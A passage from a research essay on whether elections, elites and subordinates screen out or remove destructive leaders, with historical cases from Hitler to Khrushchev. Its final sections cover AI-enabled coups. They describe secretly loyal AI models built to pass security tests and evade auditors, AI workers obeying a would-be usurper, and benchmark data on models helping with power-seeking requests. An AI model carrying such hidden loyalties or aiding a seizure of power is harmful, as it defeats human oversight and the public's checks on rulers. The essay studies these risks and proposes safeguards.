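|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (Hall) | 14% | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| 4.5 (Hall and Thompson) | 33% | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 (Bonica, Rhee and Studen) | 48% | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The general election was therefore a fairly strong filter against extremists according to the older estimates, but a very weak one according to the newest. Repeated elections would strengthen even a weak filter. If a candidate had to win five even contests, a ratio of 0.65 in each would compound to about 0.12 overall, and a ratio of 0.95 would compound to about 0.77.

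Primaries can instead favour extremists. In the state elections that Good Authority describes, extreme candidates did better than moderates in primaries, and that advantage had not declined. Fowler and Fu (2026) are more sceptical that primaries are to blame for polarisation. They find little evidence that primaries systematically select more extreme politicians, and states' members of Congress became, if anything, less extreme when primaries replaced party conventions.

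Who chooses to run may matter more than either kind of election. Niskanen Center's *If Moderates Are Electable, Why Are Ideologues Winning?* (2019) summarises Hall's later finding that moderates run for office less often than extremists because office has become less rewarding and more burdensome, especially for moderates. Thorsen's argument about dangerous roads to power follows the same logic.

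### How extreme is an "extremist"?

An extremist in these studies is usually an ordinary politician. Hall's main analysis includes only primaries in which the two candidates were at least about a third as far apart ideologically as the typical Democrat and the typical Republican in Congress. The "extremist" might want deeper tax cuts or a more generous health programme than the rival. Nearly all of these candidates accept that they must leave office if they lose.

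Hall's estimated penalty for extremism more than doubled in the 5 per cent of primaries where the candidates were furthest apart, which gives some support to the idea that voters penalise fanaticism much more than mild extremism. But a scale based on positions on taxes, guns and health care does not measure certainty, hatred or willingness to use any means. Martin Luther King Jr. would have had a radical score on such a scale. A politician with ordinary donors and middling views on everything else would look moderate even while planning to expel a minority.

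Fanatics may also be too rare in this data to study. This could be because parties, donors and voters stop nearly all of them, or because few run. Elections for one seat in a 435-member legislature are a poor guide in any case, since a fanatic in one of those seats can do little harm.

### Better-educated leaders

Democracies might also choose leaders who are better in general. Besley and Reynal-Querol (2011), in *Do Democracies Select More Educated Leaders?*, compared the education of more than 1,400 national leaders who held power between 1848 and 2004. Democracies were about 20 per cent more likely than autocracies to select highly educated leaders. The comparison controls for lasting differences between countries and for the general rise in education over time, so the gap is not just a result of rich countries tending to be democratic.

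This is good evidence that democracies select leaders for some traits, but education is a poor proxy for harmlessness. Abimael Guzmán of Shining Path was a philosophy professor, Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, had a doctorate in literature, and several Khmer Rouge leaders had studied in Paris. Requiring a university degree would have excluded Hitler, who left school without finishing, but also Lincoln.

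### Hitler's appointment in 1933

Germany in 1933 is the most important case against the idea that democracy filters out destructive ideologues. Hitler had led a violent coup attempt in 1923, published his racial doctrine, and never governed anything. He closely fits Mukunda's description of an unfiltered leader. He became chancellor legally, after his party won more votes than any other.

The Nazis were a fringe party until the Great Depression.

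| Parliamentary election | Nazi share of the vote |
|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% |
| September 1930 | 18.3% |
| July 1932 | 37.3% |
| November 1932 | 33.1% |

The electoral filter clearly weakened. In just over four years, the Nazi Party's share of the vote rose about fourteenfold, though Hitler's doctrine had not changed. The vote is an imperfect measure of support for that doctrine, because Nazi campaigns in these years focused more on unemployment, communism and national humiliation than on Jews. But the party's voters must have known about its hatred of Jews and the violence of its stormtroopers.

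Even so, most voters rejected Hitler whenever they had a free choice. In the presidential election of April 1932 he lost to the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, by 53 to 37 per cent. Hitler lost this winner-take-all contest, although Mukunda's book, in Koch's summary, argues that extreme leaders are more likely to gain power in winner-take-all systems. Parties won seats in parliament in proportion to their votes, so a third of the vote gave him great bargaining power. After July 1932 the Nazis and the Communists together held more than half the seats, so no democratic government could win a majority against them.

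German governments had relied on President Hindenburg's emergency powers since 1930, so the choice of chancellor depended on him and the few people he trusted. This was a much smaller winning coalition than the constitution's drafters had intended. In August 1932 Hindenburg refused to make Hitler chancellor. By January 1933 the Nazis had lost 2 million votes, were short of money and had just lost one of their most senior organisers, Gregor Strasser.

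Conservative politicians then helped Hitler become chancellor, a post he had failed to win through elections. Franz von Papen, a former chancellor who wanted to return to power, proposed a cabinet with Hitler at its head, himself as vice-chancellor and conservatives in most other posts. Hindenburg agreed, and appointed Hitler on 30 January. The conservatives needed Hitler because their main party, the German National People's Party, had won only about 8 per cent of the vote in November. Papen boasted that they would soon have Hitler in a corner. The cabinet included only two other Nazis, but one, Hermann Göring, took control of the police in Prussia, where about three fifths of the population lived.

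The conservatives had ample information about Hitler, who had been a public figure for a decade. They thought they could control him, and they shared several of his aims, including rearmament, the destruction of the left and an end to parliamentary government. Antisemitism was also common among them. His doctrine therefore hurt him less with them than it would have with Social Democrats or trade unions, whose consent he did not need.

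The election results show that a destructive ideologue can win mass support in a crisis but may still struggle to win a majority. The bargain that made Hitler chancellor shows that a few powerful people can give such a person power when they need his followers and do not expect to be his victims. Hitler needed both the votes and the bargain, because Papen would have had no use for him without his voters, and his party might have declined without help from Papen and Hindenburg.

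### Scrutiny, coalitions and limits on the office

Of these features, the need for a broad coalition seems to do the most to screen out extremists. The best evidence comes from Hall's safe districts, where the rules and the kinds of candidate were much the same as elsewhere, but the nominee could win with one party's votes and the penalty for extremism almost vanished. Hitler lost the 1932 presidential election, in which he had to win more votes than Hindenburg across the whole country, but became chancellor in 1933, when he needed the support of only a handful of conservatives. Party loyalty can reduce the need for a broad coalition without any change to the law, because a candidate whose own side will vote for anyone needs to persuade fewer people.

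A broad coalition helps screen out extremists only if it includes people with a reason to object. White voters in the American South elected segregationists for decades while their states stopped most black citizens from voting. A majority may also support a doctrine that harms a small minority, even if that minority has full voting rights.

Repeated scrutiny makes a coalition better at rejecting people, since voters and colleagues cannot object to what they do not know. This would explain why voters penalise extreme incumbents more consistently than extreme challengers. However, scrutiny would have done little to stop Buchanan or Hitler, because the people who chose them already knew enough about both men. Scrutiny also keeps out some leaders like Churchill. A broad coalition may reject them too, since a majority can be as conventional as a party elite.

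Limits on an office's power reduce the harm a bad choice can do, but they don't directly screen out anyone. They may also deter some people who want to remake society, by making the job less attractive to them. The limits protect a country only while the person in office cannot remove them. On 23 March 1933, 52 days after Hitler became chancellor, the German parliament passed a law that let his cabinet legislate without it. By then the police had arrested many of the Communist members and stormtroopers filled the building, and only the Social Democrats voted against the law.

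## Are destructive leaders removed once in office?

After March 1933, German voters had no way to remove Hitler, which left only his colleagues, his army or a foreign power to do it. Most dictators face the same three threats, and the greatest comes from their colleagues.

### How dictators lose power

Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 303 dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means outside their country's rules. Insiders such as ministers and army officers overthrew 205 of them, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings brought down 32, public pressure for democracy another 30, assassins 20 and foreign powers 16. About a third of all dictators left in other ways, such as dying of natural causes, so insiders removed a little under half of the total.

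Those figures do not show whether destructive ideologues fall sooner than other rulers, even though they make removal look like a strong filter. They cover all dictators, and a coup in which one greedy general replaces another counts the same as one that ends a massacre.

Evidence on revolutionary governments suggests that destructive leaders are not removed once in office. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) lists 20 autocracies since 1900 that came out of violent social revolutions, including the regimes of Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot. About 71 per cent of them lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19 per cent of other autocracies. Armies overthrew only two, in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, and both had dropped or softened many of their radical policies.

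*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) traces the staying power of radical revolutionary governments to war. These governments provoke powerful enemies at home and abroad. Some fall quickly, as in Hungary in 1919 and Afghanistan in 2001. Those that survive emerge with a united leadership and an army whose commanders belong to the movement, and the war has usually destroyed any organisation that could lead an opposition. More pragmatic revolutionaries avoid such wars, so they never develop these defences.

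If that is right, insiders are more likely to remove moderate revolutionaries than radical ones, which is the opposite of what a filter should do. But twenty regimes are too few to be confident about this. A regime can also outlast its leader, as the Soviet Union did when it survived for 27 years after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him.

### Why purges protect a ruler

In Svolik's account, a dictator's allies can restrain him only by threatening a coup. He therefore has a reason to weaken them in steps so small that no single step seems to justify the risk of rebelling. Each success makes the next step safer for him, until his allies can no longer credibly threaten a coup and he rules alone.

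Suppose a dictator has eight senior colleagues, any five of whom could overthrow him together, and each has a 70 per cent chance of joining a plot (the figures are invented). The chance that at least five would join is about 81 per cent. If he arrests three and replaces them with people who owe him everything, all five of the others would have to join, and the chance of that is 17 per cent (0.7⁵). Even if fear of being next makes each of them 90 per cent likely to join, the chance is only 59 per cent. After a fourth arrest it is zero, because only four of the original colleagues remain. His colleagues therefore have their best chance of removing him at the start, when they have the least reason to think they are in danger.

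Stalin's colleagues missed their chance to remove him. Khrushchev later reported that the secret police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934. Stalin also purged about 90 per cent of the top military officials in 1937 and 1938, and Levitsky and Way point out that the army never challenged him. In June 1941 he ignored repeated warnings of a German invasion, lost huge areas of the country within days and retreated to his country house. When a few members of the Politburo came to see him there, he reportedly seemed to expect them to arrest him, but they left him in charge.

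It is less clear whether the purges kept him safe. Levitsky and Way think Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot purged their parties to concentrate power, not because they faced serious plots, and that the leadership was already so united that even a purge could not split it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* that leaders make their regimes more autocratic when they fear a coup by other members of the elite. Few rulers fall after a purge, and colleagues who have watched one rarely act against the ruler. This does not prove that purging works, because although a frightened ruler may need a purge, one who is already safe can carry one out with little risk.

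### A government that its own members keep

In *Political Selection and Persistence of Bad Governments* (2010), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin proposed a reason other than fear of arrest for insiders to tolerate a bad ruler. In their VoxEU summary, they accept that talent can be hard to recognise, but point out that this does not explain why incompetent people stay in office after everyone has seen them at work.

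The paper's answer is that any change of government may lead to further changes. For example, a country might be ruled by three people who govern badly, Xavier, Yves and Zoe, while three more capable people, Anna, Ben and Clara, are out of power. A change of government needs the support of most citizens and at least one current member of the ruling group. Each member gets 10 units a year for holding a seat. Everyone in the country also gets 1 unit a year under the present group, 3 under a mixed group and 5 under Anna, Ben and Clara.

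1. Xavier now gets 11 a year, 10 for his seat and 1 from the government's performance.
2. Someone suggests replacing Yves and Zoe with Anna and Ben. Xavier would then get 13, so he is tempted to agree.
3. Once Anna and Ben are in the group, they can replace Xavier with Clara. Citizens would support it, and Anna and Ben would each go from 13 to 15.
4. Xavier would then have no seat and get 5 a year. Since he can see this coming, he refuses the change in step 2.

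Yves and Zoe reason the same way, so the three worst candidates can govern indefinitely. Anna and Ben could break the deadlock with a binding promise to keep Xavier, but nobody can enforce such a promise against a government. The officials who failed to support Peng Dehuai at Lushan may have been in a similar position, because a party that admitted its mistake would have had good reason to replace them too.

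The same example shows when insiders do act. Suppose Xavier thinks there is a chance p that a colleague will push him out anyway. Staying loyal is then worth 11 − 10p to him, which is less than 5, the value of eventually losing his seat to a better government, once p is above 60 per cent. A ruler who makes his colleagues feel that insecure gives them a motive to remove him, so he is safe only if he has also taken away their means of doing it. The threshold would be higher where a failed plot means death.

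The model deals with competence and assumes everybody agrees on which government is best. That assumption may not hold when a ruler's colleagues share his doctrine.

### Mussolini, Khrushchev and Hitler

Benito Mussolini had ruled Italy for more than 20 years when the Allies landed in Sicily in July 1943. Two weeks later the Grand Council of Fascism, a body of senior party figures, met for the first time since 1939. Dino Grandi, a former foreign minister, proposed that the king resume command of the armed forces. Grandi had brought hand grenades in case Mussolini tried to arrest them all, but Mussolini went home after 19 of the 28 people present voted for the proposal. The king dismissed him the next day and had police arrest him as he left the royal villa.

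Nikita Khrushchev was removed even more quietly. He had split the party's regional organisations into separate branches for industry and farming, which cut the power of regional secretaries who had once supported him, and he was planning further changes. Leonid Brezhnev and others spent months sounding out members of the Central Committee one at a time. The head of the KGB, who was in the plot, changed the guards before Khrushchev flew back from a holiday in October 1964. The Central Committee accepted his resignation the next day, and he retired on a pension. He reportedly told a colleague that nobody would have dared to suggest retirement to Stalin, and that ending this fear was his own achievement.

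He was probably right. His colleagues could plot against him because he had not killed people like them. A dictator who gives up terror is easier to remove, so insiders can end up removing the less dangerous rulers.

Germany had at least as many plots, but none worked. In 1938 several officers planned to arrest Hitler if he went to war over Czechoslovakia, but gave up when Britain and France gave him the territory he had demanded. In November 1939 Georg Elser, a carpenter working alone, hid a bomb in a Munich beer hall, and Hitler left 13 minutes before it exploded. In March 1943 officers smuggled a bomb onto his plane, but it did not explode. On 20 July 1944 Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg left a briefcase bomb beside him at a conference. Someone moved the briefcase behind a thick table support, and Hitler survived with minor injuries.

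Luck affected these outcomes, but it mattered so much in Germany because the plotters could remove Hitler only by killing him and then taking over Berlin before his supporters could react. Italy's king could dismiss Mussolini as prime minister, and a committee could remove Khrushchev. Hitler became head of state as well as chancellor in August 1934, and every soldier had since sworn obedience to him by name. His cabinet had not met since early 1938, and no party body had the right to vote him out.

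The events in Berlin on 20 July 1944 show how much depended on Hitler's survival. The conspirators sent a guard battalion under Major Otto Ernst Remer to seal off the government quarter. Joseph Goebbels, one of the ministers inside, put Remer on the telephone to Hitler. Remer recognised his voice and turned his men against the coup. Hitler's survival would have mattered less if the leadership could have lawfully dismissed him.

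The motives were more alike than the methods. Most of the Italians acted because Italy was losing the war, and the Russians because Khrushchev threatened their careers. Some German conspirators, including Stauffenberg, were horrified by the murder of Jews and prisoners, but the army leaders they needed had mostly gone along with Hitler while he was winning. By the time of the July 1944 plot, most of the Holocaust's victims were already dead. Insiders are therefore more likely to remove a ruler who is ruining his own side than one who is killing outsiders, and they usually act after the damage has become obvious.

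Removing a leader does not necessarily remove the danger. German troops freed Mussolini in September 1943 and made him head of a puppet government in northern Italy. That government executed five of the men who had voted against him, including his son-in-law. The Germans also began deporting Italian Jews, whom Mussolini's earlier government had persecuted but not handed over.

### How the most destructive regimes ended

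80,000 Hours lists war, resistance and the deaths of dictators as the forces that have ended totalitarian regimes so far. The table shows how eight very destructive regimes ended. Several of them were responsible for atrocities that *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* ranks among the worst since 1800.

| Regime | What ended the leader's rule | What happened to the regime |
|---|---|---|
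| Taiping Heavenly Kingdom, from 1851 | Hong Xiuquan died in his besieged capital in 1864 | Government troops took the capital weeks later |
| Soviet Union under Stalin | A stroke in 1953, after about 25 years | It lasted until 1991 |
| Nazi Germany, from 1933 | Hitler killed himself in 1945 as Soviet troops closed in | Allied armies destroyed it |
| Japan in the Second World War | Other insiders forced Hideki Tōjō to resign in 1944 | It fought on until its defeat in 1945 |
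| North Korea, from 1948 | Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il died of natural causes | It survives under a third Kim |
| China under Mao, from 1949 | Natural death in 1976, after 27 years | The party still rules |
| Khmer Rouge, from 1975 | Vietnam's invasion in 1979 | It fell with its leader |
| Rwanda's genocidal government, 1994 | A rebel army won the civil war | It fell after about 100 days |

Insiders removed the leader in only one of the eight cases, Tōjō's, and his resignation did not end the war. This is a much lower share than in Svolik's data, but the table is not a random sample. A ruler whose colleagues overthrow him in his first year has little time to kill millions of people, so he is unlikely to appear in it. The table therefore does not show how many similar cases removal prevented.

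Foreign armies play a smaller role in a broader count of atrocities. *How very massive atrocities end* (Conley and Hazlett, 2021) covers all 43 atrocities since 1945 in which a government or armed group killed at least 50,000 civilians. In 16 cases the killers finished what they set out to do. In another 16 they stayed in power but changed to a strategy that did not require mass killing. The remaining 11 ended in military defeat. Foreign intervention was the main cause of the end in only four of the 43. *When states go bad* (Bellamy, 2015) covers only killing by states and finds that around half of the episodes ended only when the perpetrators decided to stop.

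Some of the changes of strategy may have amounted to removing a leader. The World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology*, which summarises Conley and Hazlett's study, lists shifts of power within the responsible organisation among the possible causes. The atrocities that went to plan were the shortest, lasting 3.9 years on average compared with 7.3 for the rest, so a ruler may achieve his aims while his colleagues wait for him to fail.

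Foreign governments have seldom invaded to protect a regime's victims. African Arguments' *How Genocides End* points out that those who overthrew the Nazis, the Khmer Rouge, Idi Amin and Saddam Hussein all acted mainly for other reasons, usually that the regime had attacked its neighbours or threatened a great power. Amin had killed Ugandans for years without being removed, but after his troops invaded Tanzania in 1978, Tanzania's army drove him out of Uganda the following year. His recklessness abroad fits poorly with Kenneth Waltz's use of him in 1981 as an example of a ruler whom danger made cautious.

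### When assassins hit and when they miss

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) studies what removing a leader changes by comparing countries where an assassination attempt succeeded with countries where one narrowly failed. Whether a bullet kills a president or just misses is largely luck, so the second group is a good comparison for the first. Simply comparing countries that lost a dictator with countries that kept one is a poor way to measure the effect of removal, because a regime that loses its leader is often already in trouble.

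"Hit or Miss? The Effect of Assassinations on Institutions and War" identifies 251 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004 in which the attacker used the weapon. The leader died in 59 of them. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. There was no comparable effect when the leader was a democrat. The results for war were weaker. Successful attempts seemed to make small conflicts worse, and there was some sign that they helped to end large ones.

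Killing one leader can therefore matter a great deal, but a difference of 13 points means that only about one in eight of these killings changed the outcome. Failed attempts may also account for part of the gap, since a dictator who survives one has an excuse for a crackdown. After the attempt on Hitler's life on 20 July 1944, the Nazis arrested thousands of people and executed many who had no part in the plot.

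The study does not separate ideologues from other autocrats, so it provides little evidence about ideologues specifically. It also measures what happens after a leader is removed by chance, and its findings may not apply to palace coups. A coup leaves the plotters in charge, and they may be no more interested in democracy than the leader they removed.

### Orders that others did not carry out

Even if nobody removes a destructive ruler, the people under him can still refuse his orders. On 19 March 1945, with Allied armies on both sides of Germany, Hitler ordered the destruction of every transport link, factory, supply depot and communications system that the enemy might use. Germans would have needed most of these to survive the following winter. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, had objected in a memorandum. According to Speer, Hitler answered that if the war was lost, the nation was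 lost too, and that the nation had proved the weaker one.

Speer then travelled around the country urging officers, local party leaders and factory managers not to comply. At the end of March he persuaded Hitler to put him in charge of carrying out the order, and used this authority to have plants temporarily disabled instead of blown up. The army still demolished many bridges, but most of German industry escaped.

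Much of this account comes from Speer himself, who first told it publicly while on trial for his life at Nuremberg and later repeated it in a best-selling memoir. Historians have since shown that he lied about other matters, including how much he knew of the Holocaust, and he probably exaggerated his own part here. Factory owners did not need a minister to tell them to save their factories, and in many places the Allies arrived too soon for anyone to carry out the order. But a smaller role for Speer makes the refusal look more widespread, because thousands of people who expected to go on living in Germany did not help Hitler ruin it.

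The other example involves an ally instead of subordinates. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles in Cuba and Fidel Castro expected an American attack within one to three days. On the night of 26 October 1962, he wrote to Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. He added that this would be the moment to eliminate the danger for ever, "however harsh and terrible the solution would be".

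Khrushchev took this as a proposal for a nuclear first strike on the United States. He replied on 30 October, two days after agreeing to withdraw the missiles, that it would have started a thermonuclear war in which Cuba would have burned first. Castro wrote back that Khrushchev had misunderstood him, and that he had wanted the Soviet Union to attack only after the Americans had invaded Cuba and attacked the Soviet troops there.

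The letter supports Castro's claim that he was recommending a nuclear attack only if Cuba was invaded. But even on his reading, he was asking for a nuclear response to an invasion that might have been entirely non-nuclear. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the crisis, later recalled Castro telling him in 1992 that he had recommended using the weapons and had expected Cuba to be destroyed. In 2010 Castro told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that, knowing what he knew by then, it had not been worth it. He may have acted out of fear, thinking his country was doomed anyway, rather than because he wanted a nuclear war for the sake of socialism. He stayed in power for more than four decades after the crisis.

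Refusal saved far fewer people when the victims were outsiders. In July 1942 a German police battalion of about 500 men received orders to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish village. Their commander offered to excuse anyone who did not feel able to do it. The historian Christopher Browning, who studied later interrogations of the men, found that only about a dozen accepted the offer at once. More dropped out during the day, but the others killed about 1,500 people.

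Refusals are more likely to stop an order when a ruler needs more people to carry it out. If all of ten officials must obey and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the order has only a 35 per cent chance of going ahead (0.9¹⁰). If any one of the ten can do the job, it goes ahead unless all ten refuse, which almost never happens. Demolishing a country's industry is closer to the first case, and shooting unarmed villagers is closer to the second. Rulers can also choose whom to ask. Levitsky and Way note that security forces have often refused to fire on protesters, partly for fear of prosecution, and that this brought down several autocracies, including those of Serbia in 2000 and Tunisia in 2011. Forces that grew out of a revolution have usually obeyed, as in Beijing in 1989 and in Iran in 2009 and 2019.

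Hitler could not blow up Germany's factories himself, and Castro did not control the missiles on his own island. Both needed other people to act, and those people had their own reasons not to. Removing a ruler also depends on other people, but they have to do more than refuse to act. A factory manager could frustrate Hitler by doing nothing, while Grandi needed 18 other votes and a king willing to have Mussolini arrested.

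## Would AI remove the dependence on other people that restrains leaders?

If machines had been doing the jobs of Germany's factory managers in March 1945, Hitler's demolition order might have gone ahead. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could free leaders from depending on other people, even in established democracies. (Forethought is a research organisation in Oxford that studies the effects of advanced AI.)

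They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They accept that this is far beyond the AI of 2025. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at about 10 per cent. This estimate is a judgement because there are no past cases to count.

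### Loyal workers, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

A head of state could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief above all. A chief executive could replace engineers with AI systems that follow any legal instruction. Forethought expects the public and officials to object to such systems, but thinks a war, an arms race or pressure from the top could overcome their objections. A leader would not need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other troops stayed out of the way.

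Loyal AI workers would mainly make leaders harder to remove. Ministers and officers overthrow a dictator by persuading soldiers and officials to stop obeying him. If AI did those jobs, they would have nobody to persuade. Selectorate theory calls the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power the winning coalition. That coalition could shrink to almost no one, so the ruler could spend nearly all the state's revenue on his doctrine. He could also replace the people who had helped him take power. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that countries would no longer need an empowered and healthy population to compete with each other, which would remove another reason to treat citizens well.

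AI soldiers would also be less independent of each other than human ones. In the earlier example, an order that needed ten officials had only a 35 per cent chance of going ahead, because each might refuse separately. Ten copies of one AI system have the same training, so they would probably all obey or all refuse. With the same 10 per cent chance of refusal, the order would go ahead 90 per cent of the time. Shared training could also help the public, because a system trained to refuse 99 per cent of the time would be a stronger check than the ten officials.

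Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) defines a secretly loyal AI as one that someone has intentionally made to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to users or auditors. Forethought describes how such a loyalty could spread from a company to an army.

1. A chief executive replaces human researchers with AI systems that obey him.
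2. He tells them to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him.
3. That generation passes its security tests and gives its successors the same loyalty.
4. The armed forces buy systems that these successors designed, and he orders them to seize power.

This would weaken the contest stage most, because nobody can vet or oppose a contender they have not noticed. Pol Pot similarly hid behind Prince Sihanouk, but he still had to recruit tens of thousands of soldiers. Early evidence suggests that hidden loyalties are hard to find. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI models narrow secret loyalties. Auditors who questioned the models directly never uncovered these loyalties, even when they knew roughly what to look for. Nobody has yet shown that a model can be given a broader loyalty, in which it judges when and how to help its hidden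 master.

A few people could also have exclusive access to the most capable AI. They might use it to hack into an army's robots, design weapons in secret, or find legal ways to dismantle the checks on an elected leader. A contender with such help would need fewer allies, which would weaken the contest stage. Entry would also change, because only people with access would be serious contenders.

Coups often succeed by looking unstoppable, and exclusive access to AI would also help plotters look that way. Major Remer turned against the July 1944 plot after hearing Hitler's voice on the telephone. Plotters with full control of the army's communications could have blocked the call.

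Exclusive access has already occurred on a small scale. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Two months later Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards. The restriction gave defenders time to repair their software, but it also let one company decide who could have the tool.

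### Safeguards and the people who would have to accept them

Forethought recommends several kinds of safeguard:

- Rules. AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties. No single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and armies should buy it from several independent developers.
- Technical enforcement. Outside auditors should look for hidden loyalties, with access to the model's internal workings and training data. Security should be strong enough to stop even a company's most senior executives from tampering with its models.
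- Shared power. Legislators, courts, auditors and a large number of employees should know what the best AI can do, and many of them should be able to use it. Governments should avoid merging all advanced AI development into one project unless other dangers require it.

A powerful leader might remove these safeguards. Forethought replies that changing some of them, such as the terms of a contract between a government and an AI company, requires another party's consent. It also argues that powerful people do not know which of them will get the chance to seize power, so most have reason to support protections now.

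Experience in 2026 suggests that leaders may resist the safeguards that bind them. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) compares military AI with nuclear weapons, which also put overwhelming force under the control of a handful of people. Torges expects commanders to welcome measures that prove an order is genuine or limit the damage from a hack, since these protect their control. He thinks they are more likely to resist a rule that a second person must approve their orders, or that subordinates may refuse illegal ones. These rules are the ones that would stop a dangerous commander, but they usually need the commander's agreement.

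Contracts have run into the same difficulty, because a government that may be unable to rewrite a contract on its own can still refuse to sign it. *What everyone is missing about Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked for a clause against the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, a practice US law allowed, and that the Pentagon refused.

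### Rivals and physical limits

Other people might have AI as good as a would-be usurper's. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that several American companies and China are developing advanced AI and that none has an insurmountable lead. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus give a 74 per cent chance that power will remain divided after AI transforms the world. With several similar projects, one developer's AI could check another's for hidden loyalties.

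This is probably the strongest reason for optimism, but Forethought gives three reasons why the number of leading projects could fall. Training costs are rising, governments may merge projects for security, and the first AI that can do AI research may give its owner a rapidly growing lead. Rivals are also less able to restrain an official who can command several companies at once. A foreign rival may protect only its own country. North Korea's neighbours are far richer, but its nuclear weapons help deter them from intervening.

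Physical limits could also slow a coup. Building a private robot army would require factories, raw materials and electricity, and today it would take years and attract attention. Forethought grants that robots still need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task, but argues that AI may eventually do this work in months and without human witnesses. Several of its other scenarios need no new factories, because the usurper takes over the army's existing robots or uses AI to win a conventional struggle for power.

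Physical limits therefore seem to protect countries better against a company executive with no army than against a head of state who already has one. They also give people time to respond, but this helps only if somebody notices the danger and acts.

### Would AI refuse?

Human soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and developers could train AI to do the same. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 American and Chinese language models respond to requests for help in gaining power. On average, the models refused 23.6 per cent of requests when the user wanted to take power from someone else. They refused 13.8 per cent when an individual would lose power and 41.3 per cent when a whole society would. The paper also found some evidence that models were more reluctant to help users who were already powerful.

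The models refused requests to seize power over a country more often than requests to take a colleague's job, but they still helped with most of the requests that affected a society. Refusal rates for all requests to shift power ranged from 1 per cent to 35 per cent across models, so a usurper who could choose between models could pick one that rarely refuses.

These figures are a poor guide to whether AI would join a coup. Many ambitions are legitimate and the requests named no illegal methods, so refusing them all would be a mistake. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and sent only one message at a time. More importantly, they tested models as ordinary customers use them. Forethought notes that employees of AI companies can use versions with few safety restrictions, and the leaders of a company or a state could demand them too.

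Even an AI that always obeyed the law might fail to stop a tyrant. Hitler became chancellor legally and could soon make new laws himself, so such an AI might have served him and refused to help Stauffenberg try to kill him. *Blind Refusal* (2026) documents a similar problem in current models, which refuse to help users get round even unjust or illegitimate rules. In one test case, a volunteer wanted to keep leaving water in the desert for refugees after a new law made this a crime. He asked how to hide his truck's location, and the model refused to tell him.

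Someone also has to decide what the law means when officials disagree. If AI systems follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, that person gains enormous power. If the systems defer to a committee or a court, its members could stage a coup. If the systems interpret the rules for themselves, someone trying to seize power may find a loophole. Forethought finds none of these three approaches safe. Its firmest advice is to test the systems on as many strange and disputed cases as possible before anyone depends on them.

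### Would more people try?

Thorsen argues that dangerous roads to power deter people who mainly want comfort or money, which leaves a higher share of believers among those who still seek it. AI could reverse this effect. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that a coup that relied on manipulation and involved little bloodshed might attract people who would never start a violent one. The paper concludes that fanatics and malevolent people might be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt an AI-enabled coup, though they would do far more harm if they won.

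A larger pool of people willing to try to seize power would contain a smaller share of fanatics but produce more attempts. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people would attempt a dangerous seizure of power, four of them fanatics. If the seizure were bloodless, 100 people would attempt it, ten of them fanatics. Everyone has the same chance of success, and the first to succeed rules permanently.

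| | Dangerous seizure | Bloodless seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fanatics among those who try | 40% | 10% |
| If each attempt has a 2% chance: someone wins | 18% | 87% |
| If each attempt has a 2% chance: a fanatic wins | 7% | 9% |
| If each attempt has a 10% chance: someone wins | 65% | almost 100% |
| If each attempt has a 10% chance: a fanatic wins | 26% | 10% |

When attempts rarely succeed, the wider pool makes a usurper far more likely and a fanatical one slightly more likely. When attempts succeed more often, somebody will probably win with or without the wider pool, so its lower share of fanatics reduces the chance that the winner is one. A bloodless route to power could therefore make rule by a fanatic less likely while making one-person rule almost certain.

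Safeguards could shrink the pool of contenders again. Forethought hopes they would prevent most coup attempts, because many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if an easy chance came up. Fanatics would then make up a higher share of those still willing to try. In the example with a 2 per cent chance per attempt, going from 100 contenders back to ten greatly reduces the risk of any coup but reduces the risk of a fanatical ruler only from 9 to 7 per cent. Safeguards that also made each attempt less likely to succeed would reduce that risk further.

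### Would secure power make rulers better?

If almost any ruler became kind once he was safe, it would matter much less who won. Seth Herd argues for something close to this in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, where he says that competition for power corrupts people but that "secure power probably purifies" them. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.)

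Herd thinks no ruler in history has had secure power. Most kings and dictators risked death, often along with their families, if they lost control. They also needed their subjects' labour, so treating them kindly could mean losing income, as Russian nobles would have if they had freed their serfs. Herd says he learned about serfdom entirely by asking AI models. Rulers also made terrible mistakes because officials lied to them. One Soviet party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that production suffered for years.

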